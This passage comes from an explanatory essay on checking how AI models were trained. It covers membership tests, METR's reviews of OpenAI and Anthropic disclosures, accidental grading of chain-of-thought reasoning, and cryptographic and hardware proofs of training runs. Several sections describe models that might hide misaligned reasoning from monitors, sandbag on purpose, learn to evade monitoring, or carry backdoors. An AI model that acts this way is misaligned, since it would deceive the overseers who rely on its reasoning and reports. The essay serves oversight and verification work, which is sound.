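Someone without access to the training data can run a membership test on the finished model to look for signs that it was trained on a particular text. These tests usually rely on the fact that training lowers a model's loss on the text it trains on. If a model predicts a passage unusually well, it may have been trained on that passage, or the passage may just be simple or similar to other texts.

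Early tests seemed to work well because their designers compared old texts, which the model could have seen, with texts written after its training. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed in 2024 that simple programs could often do better on those comparisons from dates and changes in vocabulary alone, without using the model. In the same year, Michael Duan and colleagues compared texts from the same sources and found that most tests did barely better than guessing.

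In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried a much more demanding method. They trained many comparison models, some with a given text and some without it, and checked which group the target model resembled. The models had up to 1 billion parameters. In realistic settings, the test ranked a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen outside text less than 70% of the time (an AUC below 0.7), compared with 50% for guessing. Retraining the same model with different random choices could also reverse many of the verdicts on individual texts.

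If scores for training texts and other texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 that wrongly flags only 1 percent of the other texts would catch about 6 percent of the training texts. Suppose an author thinks there is an even chance that a model trained on her essay. A positive result would raise her estimate to about 85 percent, but a negative one would lower it only to 49 percent. An outsider would also struggle to achieve this accuracy with a frontier model, because she could not afford to train the comparison models.

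A newspaper can combine weak signals from many articles. If the typical difference between the two groups is d standard deviations for one article, the strength of the evidence from n independent articles is roughly

d × √n

Even with d at 0.05, 10,000 articles would give a five-sigma result. The newspaper would need a comparison set of similar texts that the model cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. But the statistical significance of any small difference between drafts and edited articles would also grow with √n, which could produce an equally significant false result.

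Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this problem affects nearly all such tests. A court would want to know how often the test wrongly indicates that a model was trained on the disputed text. Measuring that would require training the same model without the text, which only the developer can do.

Long verbatim answers are much stronger evidence. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on passages of 50 tokens from the first Harry Potter book. For 42 percent of the book, the model had at least an even chance of continuing a passage word for word. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 0.2, a plausible figure for an unfamiliar novel, the chance of getting 50 in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁵.

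The same model could reproduce almost nothing from *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Meta may still have trained on the book, because models memorise repeated text much more readily, and popular books appear many times on the web, in whole or in quotations.

Publishers can prepare a better test for future work. A newspaper could write 1,000 versions of a paragraph that differ only in arbitrary details, publish one at random and keep the others secret. If a model was not trained on the paragraph, the published version has a 1 percent chance of being among the ten with the lowest loss. A court that treated such a result as evidence of training would therefore know the rate of false accusations in advance. The tester would need the model's probabilities for each token, which anyone can compute from published weights but a closed developer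 would have to supply. The method cannot help the authors suing OpenAI, because no such versions were prepared before their books were published.

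## Outside reviewers who see what the public does not

Experts for the writers who sued OpenAI could search the company's data because of the lawsuit. Other outsiders see a developer's secrets because the developer invites them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed unpublished material from OpenAI and Anthropic under nondisclosure agreements and published its own conclusions. Like the IAEA, METR keeps the information it receives confidential, but it has no right to inspect anyone.

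A developer's claim that it did not reward or penalise a model's written reasoning during training is a good test of how much such a reviewer can establish. Many models write out this reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers and METR read it for signs that a model is cheating or deliberately underperforming. It is much less trustworthy if the developer scored it during training, because a model that loses points for writing "I will cheat on this test" may stop cheating or may only stop writing about it. Outsiders cannot see which text the developer's training code scored.

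### What OpenAI told METR

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI let it examine the model's reasoning and answered an "assurance checklist", a set of statements METR wanted to base its analysis on. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the published version left out details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and context about an interim report. He added that none of this had affected the conclusions.

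In its next OpenAI review, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, METR published a summary of the company's answers. OpenAI said that there was "no direct training pressure" on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR wrote that it had not independently verified these statements and was assuming they were true.

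METR could test some of the related claims. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. That fits OpenAI's statement that the model's abilities were in line with earlier trends. METR also examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign of reasoning about underperforming on purpose.

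Even if those 81 transcripts were a random sample, finding none would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate of up to 3.6 percent. A larger sample would not solve the main problem, which is that clean transcripts could come from a model with nothing to hide or from one that had learned not to write such things down. To tell these apart, METR needed to know how OpenAI had trained the model, and it had only OpenAI's answer to rely on.

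### Judging what Anthropic removed

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged this risk very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the public and unredacted versions of the report.

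METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the other material METR received: a draft of Anthropic's internal review, unpublished samples from safety tests, the evidence behind an earlier ruling on the model's abilities, and answers to a checklist like OpenAI's. Anthropic did not let METR publish the answers, but METR published the statements it had asked Anthropic to confirm. One of these statements was that the model had received no negative reward for reasoning about deception, cheating or other misaligned behaviour.

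METR examined how much Anthropic had redacted, the reasons it gave, how the need for secrecy weighed against the public interest, and whether the missing text mattered to any disagreement. Anthropic had removed details of how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR agreed that these details could help competitors or people seeking to misuse a model, and found the redactions justified on balance. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was complete.

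METR asked for more information on how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Anthropic then disclosed publicly that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which adjusts the amount of computing for improvements in method, but it did not publish the figure. METR used the estimate but could not directly verify it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the closest equivalent from that year, is stricter about redactions. It comments on how Anthropic labelled the five redactions in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety", to which METR would have added operational security. METR thought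 Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside, but said the redacted material had not greatly influenced its own conclusions.

METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what it told METR privately, though some of that information mattered. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4 percent of them. A basic human check of those tasks reassured METR, which reported the failure in its review. Anthropic's own report showed where its five redactions were but did not mention the scan failure, so people who read only that report could not have known about it.

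METR also found a problem that could be detected without confidential access. Anthropic had written that none of 16 employees surveyed thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Its system card, the technical document published with the model, showed that five had at first thought this likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

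### Answers that changed

During the 2025 review, Anthropic first told METR that training had put only negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR did not publish the amount of pressure.

This correction is a point in favour of outside review, because METR's question prompted the search. Bowman and colleagues also credited the review process with supporting changes to training meant to make the models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

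Those changes did not prevent further mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error in training Opus 4.6 that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed the error in the model's system card.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger error. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the reward code had access to the model's chain of thought in about 8 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task). These episodes covered graphical computer use, office work, and a small set of science and math problems. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

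METR had reviewed the Opus 4.6 report weeks earlier. It had the unredacted text, asked more than two dozen questions and criticised Anthropic's evidence about hidden reasoning. Neither version of its review mentions the larger error, which Anthropic had probably not found yet.

Redwood Research contrasted Anthropic's record with that of OpenAI, which it applauded for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then scanned its past training runs with a new detection system and found that it had made the same kind of mistake. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the mistake affected 1.5 percent of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review also names GPT-5.4 Instant but not GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so OpenAI's answer to METR in November 2025 may have been correct.

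Nothing in these cases suggests that either company lied, but an honest company can still give a wrong answer if it hasn't checked. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company always reports what it knows but would notice an error of this kind only 30 percent of the time. It would always deny exposure when there was none, but it would also deny it 70 percent of the time when there was some. A denial would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which should raise a reader's confidence that the reasoning had played no part in the reward from 50 percent to only 59 percent.

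Interviews have the same weakness. In 2025 METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers against the beliefs of employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed one such employee by the time it published, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one in five employees knew that an answer was wrong and would say so, one interview would have a 20 percent chance of exposing the error, and ten would have an 89 percent chance. Interviews cannot expose an error that nobody at the company knows about.

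### Checking the training records directly

Redwood estimates that someone who read 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the 8 percent error, provided they knew to look for it. The probability of finding at least one affected record among n is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the share of records affected.

| Error | Share affected | Chance of a find in 100 records | Records needed for a 95 percent chance |
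|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, smaller error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | At least 30,000 |

The smallest error calls for an automated test. Redwood suggests rerunning the reward code on random episodes with only the chain of thought changed. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the code must be using the reasoning. A reviewer could run this test on the developer's own machines without taking any data away. The developer would still have to provide a complete list of episodes, as with training data, and show that the tested code was the code used in training.

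Finding that the reward code had access to the reasoning does not show whether the model changed. OpenAI compared graders with and without access to the reasoning and found no easily measurable difference in their scores. A separate measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this measure was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

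Redwood said this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. It still saw a chance of perhaps 3 percent that the training had taught the models not to mention something alarming, such as a wish for power. If a model mentioned such goals in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only then, the pattern would be too rare to show up in OpenAI's comparisons. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case the episodes mentioning such goals would contain about 150 million tokens. (Redwood's own figure for their share of the run is ten times too large because of a multiplication error.) It is hard to say whether that would be enough to change the model. OpenAI knows how much reinforcement learning it did, but treats the amount as commercially sensitive.

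OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood therefore judged OpenAI's account by three standards. The account looks very reasonable if a reader assumes that the missing information favours OpenAI, and somewhat weaker if the reader ignores claims made without evidence. It is "absolutely not convincing" if the reader assumes that OpenAI chose its evidence to persuade, as a rival government probably would.

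A developer could truthfully answer "no" to the checklist question even if training had indirectly influenced the model's reasoning. OpenAI's assurance to METR covered only "direct" pressure. A developer can also train a new model on transcripts from an older one whose reasoning it did penalise, and the new model may inherit the older one's habits. Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of indirect influence affected Mythos Preview. Redwood adds that rewards for a model's answers can also affect its reasoning, and thinks these indirect effects could easily matter more than the accidental grading.

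### Limits on the reviewers

METR had two weeks to review GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early version on 4 November and sent OpenAI its checklist the next day. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the final version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. The reviews of Anthropic's reports took longer, with about three weeks from first draft to publication review for Opus 4.6 and more than two months for the 2025 pilot.

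The confidentiality terms gave both companies power over what METR published. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. It therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR said that OpenAI's review was informally understood to cover only confidential material, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review.

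Anthropic could have vetoed the whole Opus 4.6 review, but it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, which made a veto less useful. If METR had then published nothing, readers could have drawn their own conclusions, much as the regulator does about developers that disclose nothing in Grossman and Milgrom's theory. A reviewer's criticism can also reveal information to rivals even when every confidential passage stays hidden. METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how the scale and training of Opus 4.6 differed from those of its predecessor.

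METR's dependence on AI companies for access is a bigger problem than money. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for these assessments. It is funded by donations, but it does accept free use of the companies' models for evaluations and other research. A company that disliked a review could choose not to invite METR back. METR has still published criticism, including two significant objections to the Opus 4.6 report that Anthropic's revisions resolved and others that they did not.

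Developers have also begun to give outside reviewers broader access. For a report covered in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. This is better than a hurried test before a release, because developers may use a model internally long before they sell it. METR wrote in its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that a conventional review before release could not establish whether training was merely teaching models to evade monitoring. Establishing that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

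### From invitation to requirement

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the voluntary commitments in September's White House accord. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

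Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory, so a developer covered by its law cannot avoid scrutiny by withdrawing an auditor's invitation. SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An annual audit would also give a reviewer more time than METR had in November 2025. But an auditor who only collects signed statements would have missed the 8 percent error, as METR did. To find it, the auditor would need the right to choose training records at random and run the reward code. Payment could become a bigger problem than it is for METR, because an auditor has a reason to please a developer that hires and pays it. A regulator could reduce that conflict of interest by choosing the auditor or by repeating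 some of the checks itself.

The federal government also examines models before release, but it tells the public very little. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. METR at least tells its readers which statements it tested and which it took on trust. Without seeing the government's procedures, outsiders cannot tell whether its reviewers look at training records at all. A model's release after such a review is therefore poor evidence of how the developer trained it.

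## Proofs that a model came from a declared training run

A reviewer who samples a developer's training records also needs to know that the records are complete and that they belong to the finished model. A dishonest developer could show reviewers one set of records and train the model another way. Researchers are looking for ways to prove that a model came from a particular training transcript, which is the record of data, code, settings and checkpoints that someone else can use to repeat parts of the run.

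Repeating the whole run is the most direct test, but it takes as much computing as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, point out that a government doing this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it checked. The practical methods repeat a small random part of the run, look for signs of forgery that take less computing to detect, or use a mathematical proof instead of repetition.

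### Matching the weights on a chip to a run

During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's current weights in its memory. In Shavit's 2023 proposal, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) interrupts the work at random moments, perhaps once every ten days, and stores a hash of that piece, while the developer keeps the weights themselves. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each interruption.

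An inspector later picks chips at random from a directory of all the chips the developer owns. The inspector confirms each chip's serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes. For every hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and the transcript of a run that leads to them. The weights behind a hash contain millions or billions of numbers, so a carelessly invented transcript would almost certainly lead to different weights. Software repeats a few segments of the declared run, each from one checkpoint to the next. If the results match the declared checkpoints, the software checks the transcript for anything the rule forbids, such as too much compute or a banned kind of data.

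The inspectors see the chips, the hashes and the verdict. The developer first gives them only hashes of the transcript, then later loads the full transcript onto an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Passing the test would show that the sampled chips were working on the declared runs when they stored their hashes.

A developer could falsely claim that a suspicious hash came from the random starting weights of a run that had barely begun. It could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from weights that an inspector can regenerate from a short seed. The developer would also commit to its data and settings before training, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. It is not obvious how a developer could commit to its data in advance for reinforcement learning, because that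 data is generated during the run.

Shavit left the most important step, reliably detecting a forged transcript, as an open problem. Some developers might pay twice the cost of a run to disguise it, so forgery has to be extremely expensive. Chips also run other workloads, such as climate modelling, which firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Until it can, some chips would need exemptions, and inspectors could vouch only for the chips the developer lets them monitor.

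### How many random checks are enough

The formula for the chance of finding a faulty training record in a random sample also works for false segments. If a fraction f of the segments is false and an inspector repeats k segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. If 1 percent are false, the chance that 300 checks miss them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the inspector catches the developer about 95 percent of the time.

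This calculation assumes that the checks are random and independent, and that repeating a false segment always exposes it. The result is much worse if the test is unreliable, the cheating is rare or the developer can predict the checks.

| Situation | Chance that 300 checks expose the developer |
|---|---|
| 1% of segments false, reliable test | 95% |
| 1% false, test misses half of them at random | 78% |
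| 0.1% false, reliable test | 26% |
| 0.01% false, reliable test | 3% |
| 1% false, developer knows which segments the inspector will choose | 0% |

A test with a systematic flaw is also worse than one that misses false segments at random, because a trick that gets one false segment past the flawed test will get the others past it too.

In a run with 10,000 segments, 300 checks would repeat 3 percent of the training. Longer segments would require more compute per check, while shorter ones would require storing more checkpoints, each of which can take up terabytes for a large model.

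The same formula gives the number of chips to inspect. Shavit considers a developer with 100,000 chips as fast as the H100 and a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP. A secret run of that size, stretched over a year, could use as few as 314 chips, or 0.3 percent of the total. Inspecting 771 chips a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end. A limit of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require only 60 inspections a year, because the secret run would occupy far more chips, but a limit at the size of GPT-3's training run would require about 24,000. These figures apply to runs of at least twice the limit. A hash stored before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there.

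Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, compared with the IAEA's 280 active inspectors in 2021. The number of inspections needed rises in proportion to the chips' total speed, so a fixed FLOP limit becomes more expensive to enforce each year.

### Testing a transcript with recently learned text

Choi and her co-authors looked for a test cheap enough to apply to every segment. They used the fact that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. They measured this effect as

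memorisation = average loss on unseen texts − loss on the text in question

If the average loss on unseen texts is 3.5 and the loss on a particular text is 3.3, the memorisation of that text is 0.2. Memorisation fades as training moves on to other texts, so if a developer says the seventh segment used certain documents, memorisation of those documents should peak at the checkpoint saved right after that segment.

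Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They also found it in the published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, where it was clearer at 1 billion parameters than at 70 million. It was weaker near the end of training, when the updates become small.

A verifier can use this pattern to detect whether the developer skipped some of the declared texts. The verifier first finds the tenth of unseen texts whose loss improved least during a segment. Skipped texts should behave like unseen ones, so about a tenth of them should show equally little improvement. If only 2 percent of all the declared texts improved that little, the developer can have skipped at most 2/10, or 20 percent, of them. In trials where the researchers left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of the declared data, this upper limit consistently separated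 the altered segments from unaltered ones.

A verifier cannot use memorisation to detect undeclared additions to the training text, because it cannot test the model on documents it does not know about. But extra training moves the weights further. Adding 50 percent more text of the same kind to a segment, or 5 percent more from a different source (GitHub code), produced a suspiciously large jump in the weights. The verifier would then repeat the training for that segment. If the developer dropped some declared text to make the jump smaller, the test for omissions could detect that.

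A forger might instead start with the finished weights and design data that seems to lead to them. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the order of the documents from a hash of the dataset. Altering one document changes the whole order, so the checkpoints will no longer show memorisation where the new order would produce it.

The new tests use about 1.3 percent of the original training compute when applied to 1 percent of the data, and repeating suspicious segments takes more. The developer has to show the verifier its data, code and checkpoints, so the method suits a regulator or a court's expert better than a rival government. If the tests pass, the verifier has good statistical evidence that the model learned mainly from the declared data.

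The tests by Choi and colleagues could show whether a developer had included the safety examples it advertised, but not whether it had used one author's book. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the tests miss modest additions to a few segments, such as copyrighted works or the data for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A developer might also disguise extra training by making smaller updates than it reports. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, so it is much less useful for models like o3 that gained much of their ability that way.

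### Making a repeated segment match exactly

Repeating a segment of training on different hardware rarely gives exactly the same result, even when the developer is honest. Computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. A computer that keeps four digits and adds 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 1,000, because it rounds away each small number. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips combine them in different orders, which creates tiny differences that grow over many updates.

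Different chips can round the same calculation differently, so a verifier who repeats the training must accept weights that are only close to the declared ones, and a forger can exploit this tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), removed the need for this tolerance in small models. The trainer calculates with extra digits and then rounds. Where two chips might round in different directions, the trainer records the direction it used, and the auditor rounds the same way. The researchers got identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, for models of up to 117 million parameters.

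If repeating the training reproduces the checkpoints exactly, the parties can settle a dispute quickly. The auditor repeats the training and compares one hash that covers all the checkpoints. If it differs, the two sides compare hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through the part that contains the first disagreement, and so on. Among 10,000 checkpoints, they need at most 14 comparisons to find the first disagreement, and a judge has to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it. However, the auditor still needs enough compute for a complete second run.

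In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made a larger training run exactly repeatable. Their employer, Gensyn, works on training models across computers whose owners do not trust one another. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about 28 days. The compute formula gives about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one three-thousandth of the invented run in the first section. Gensyn's software adds numbers in a fixed order on every machine and handles extremely small numbers the way the least capable supported chip does. An ordinary processor or an Apple laptop can therefore reproduce, bit for bit, a step that the whole cluster performed.

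Gensyn released the dataset, the code, a hash for each step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Repeating a typical step on a single H100 would take about 15 minutes, and 100 steps about 25 hours, based on the speed Gensyn reports for one eight-chip machine. About 800 people with one H100 each could therefore check the entire run in a day or two, but they would have to trust or examine Gensyn's proprietary arithmetic library.

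If every step from the starting weights to the finished model matches when repeated exactly, the list of batches is complete for that model, and no undeclared document can have shaped it during those steps. The New York Times lacked this assurance when it searched OpenAI's files, because nothing showed that the files were complete. With a complete list, a search that does not find an article is strong evidence that the model never trained on an exact copy of it. If auditors check only some of the steps, the sampling formula applies again, and a few poisoned documents could be in a step that nobody repeated.

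Gensyn gave up speed and secrecy for this certainty. On the full cluster, an ordinary PyTorch version ran about five times as fast, and that comparison excludes the roughly six seconds Gensyn spent hashing each step. Gensyn also published its training data, training code and checkpoints, which a commercial developer would probably keep secret, although the same checks could run inside a closed facility.

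Newer work suggests that the speed penalty can be much smaller. *CertiSum* (2026) reports that training with 4-bit numbers gives identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips and is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces a chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, without changing the developer's code. Using it requires knowing which chip the developer used, which DeepSeek withheld for V4. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek made V4's training software deterministic from end to end, so repeating a calculation in the same environment should give the same result. At least one developer near the frontier therefore already has part of what exact checking requires.

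OPEN-1B calculates each random starting weight from only the seed and the weight's position, so the result is the same on any chip. DePue could identify Blackwell chips only because PyTorch's usual method depends on the chip's layout. If developers adopt Gensyn's method, an invited inspector will be able to repeat their runs more easily, but outsiders who have no transcript will no longer be able to identify the chips from the published weights.

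Liu and Sharma avoid storing a checkpoint for every segment. Their software computes short fingerprints of the weights before and after each update and adds them to a signed chain of records. It also repeats a random 1 percent of the updates during the run. A cheater has to either break the chain, which the fingerprints reveal, or make a false update and hope that the software does not repeat it. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the system, which reliably caught added data that the tests by Choi and colleagues missed.

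Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly through training. If a developer falsifies 300 updates and each has a 1 percent chance of being checked, the system catches at least one about 95 percent of the time. A developer who falsifies only one update escapes 99 percent of the time, though the model may later forget most of what it learned from that update.

The finished record does not reveal the developer's training method, but the program that checks the updates runs on the developer's own computers. The fast version relies on the developer being unable to imitate or alter deliberately obscured software. That assumption may be acceptable for the academic leaderboard Liu and Sharma have launched, but a rival government would have little reason to accept it about a company with skilled engineers and much at stake.

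### Proving a calculation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, and either swaps them or does not. You then say whether the balls were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be almost certain that the balls differ but still does not know which one is red.

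For a model, the prover commits to the secret weights and turns the calculation into a large set of equations. The verifier checks these at random points, which would almost certainly expose a false result. The verifier needs to trust the mathematics and the checking software, but not the developer, an inspector or a chip. A government could therefore accept such a proof even from a company it considers dishonest.

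*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) defines a proof of training as a proof that a developer correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, which reveals nothing more about either. The developer would still have to disclose its training method, because the verifier must know which calculation to check. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this method is often a trade secret. The developer would need a separate proof to show anything about the hidden dataset's contents, such as that it excludes a certain book.

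The main obstacle is the time needed to generate proofs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system built by Abbaszadeh and colleagues takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Proving all 80,957 of OPEN-1B's training steps would take more than two years even if OPEN-1B were as small as the image model, but it is 160 times larger. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system that needs less than a second per update for a model about the size of the image model. Proving only a random sample of steps would also save time. At 882 seconds each, 300 steps would take about three days.

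### Proving a property of the finished model

Liang and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed for the proof by having it cover the model's score on test texts instead. In their method, zkLLMPoT, the developer reveals the model's architecture to an auditor and commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the texts. The developer then runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produce a certain score, such as an average loss of 0.99. The auditor learns the score but not the weights.

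| What the developer proves | Model size | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One training step (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| The score of a finished model on 512 tokens (Liang and colleagues) | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |
| The same | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The times add up separate measurements of the models' main operations on artificial data, so they are not timings of complete proofs for real models. The developer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which takes about 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, committing to a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about a day on a single A100 chip.

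Although the "PoT" in its name stands for "proof of training", zkLLMPoT certifies a property of the finished checkpoint, not how the developer trained it. A developer could train on stolen books or Claude's answers, or use more chips than allowed, and still produce a valid proof that the model scores 0.99. An actual proof of training could show that a developer followed its declared procedure without showing that the model performs well.

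Committing to a model before the test data is revealed stops the developer from training one specially for the test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined earlier schemes with formal security guarantees and found that most either did not say when the prover learns the test data or assumed that the prover was honest about its data or model. Schemes that require the commitment first still certify only the model's results on the chosen tests, so a model that refuses 500 dangerous requests in an audit may comply with the next one.

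These proofs could help verify compliance with the loss limits that OpenAI has proposed. A rival could prove its model's loss on freshly written text without handing over the weights. The auditor would need many passages, however. If the loss on individual tokens typically varies by about 1, the average over one 512-token passage is uncertain by about 0.04, which is more than the 0.029 gap between OpenAI's best released and unreleased models. The developer might also commit to a deliberately weak model and keep a stronger one for its own use. To connect the tested model to a product, the developer could prove that the same committed weights produced the answers customers receive, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) classes as verifiable inference. This check would not cover a model used only inside the company.

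Researchers disagree about how soon anyone could prove that a frontier model came from a declared training run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), argue that scale is not a barrier in principle. Enforcement of compute thresholds now depends on self-reporting, and they want an alternative. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B", to use if they mature, and prefers evaluating records in isolated rooms. Given the published overheads, isolated rooms are the safer choice for a rule that has to work soon. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* suggests starting with fine-tuning, where a developer can leave the large model fixed and train only a small addition to it.

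### Showing that no other run took place

A complete proof that one run produced one model does not show what else the developer trained. Shavit notes that if companies voluntarily published hashed transcripts of their large runs, they would show that the method works and encourage others to follow, but they could still have trained undisclosed models.

An undisclosed run can matter even when nobody releases the model it produced. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on answers from an early model in the R1 series. A perfect transcript of V3's training would contain those answers, but not the training run of the model that generated them. If a rule limited the compute used to create a model, a developer could use most of the compute to train a secret model, then present a small, fully verified run for a second model trained on the secret model's answers.

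Ruling out another run therefore requires evidence about compute. A verifier has to know how many chips exist, who owns them and what each was doing. Shavit's chip directory would start at the factories, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold by then, and they would be hard to locate. Many of them also lack the secure firmware the scheme needs. The directory would also omit smuggled chips, whose numbers Epoch AI has estimated.

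The verifier may not need to identify every job run on chips in a known data centre. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes testing for a property that, it argues, ordinary use of finished models has and frontier training necessarily lacks. A developer could then show that no frontier training was under way while it continued to answer customers' questions, without revealing confidential information about them. The test could support a claim to have paused training much better than a transcript could, but it would cover only the data centres that the verifier knew about.

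## Sealed records of chip activity that inspectors can open in part

A rival government that knows about a data centre still cannot expect to see all its logs, because they contain model weights, customer data and trade secrets. It could instead ask the owner to seal a complete record of the chips' activity and later open a few randomly chosen pieces in a room from which only an agreed kind of answer can leave.

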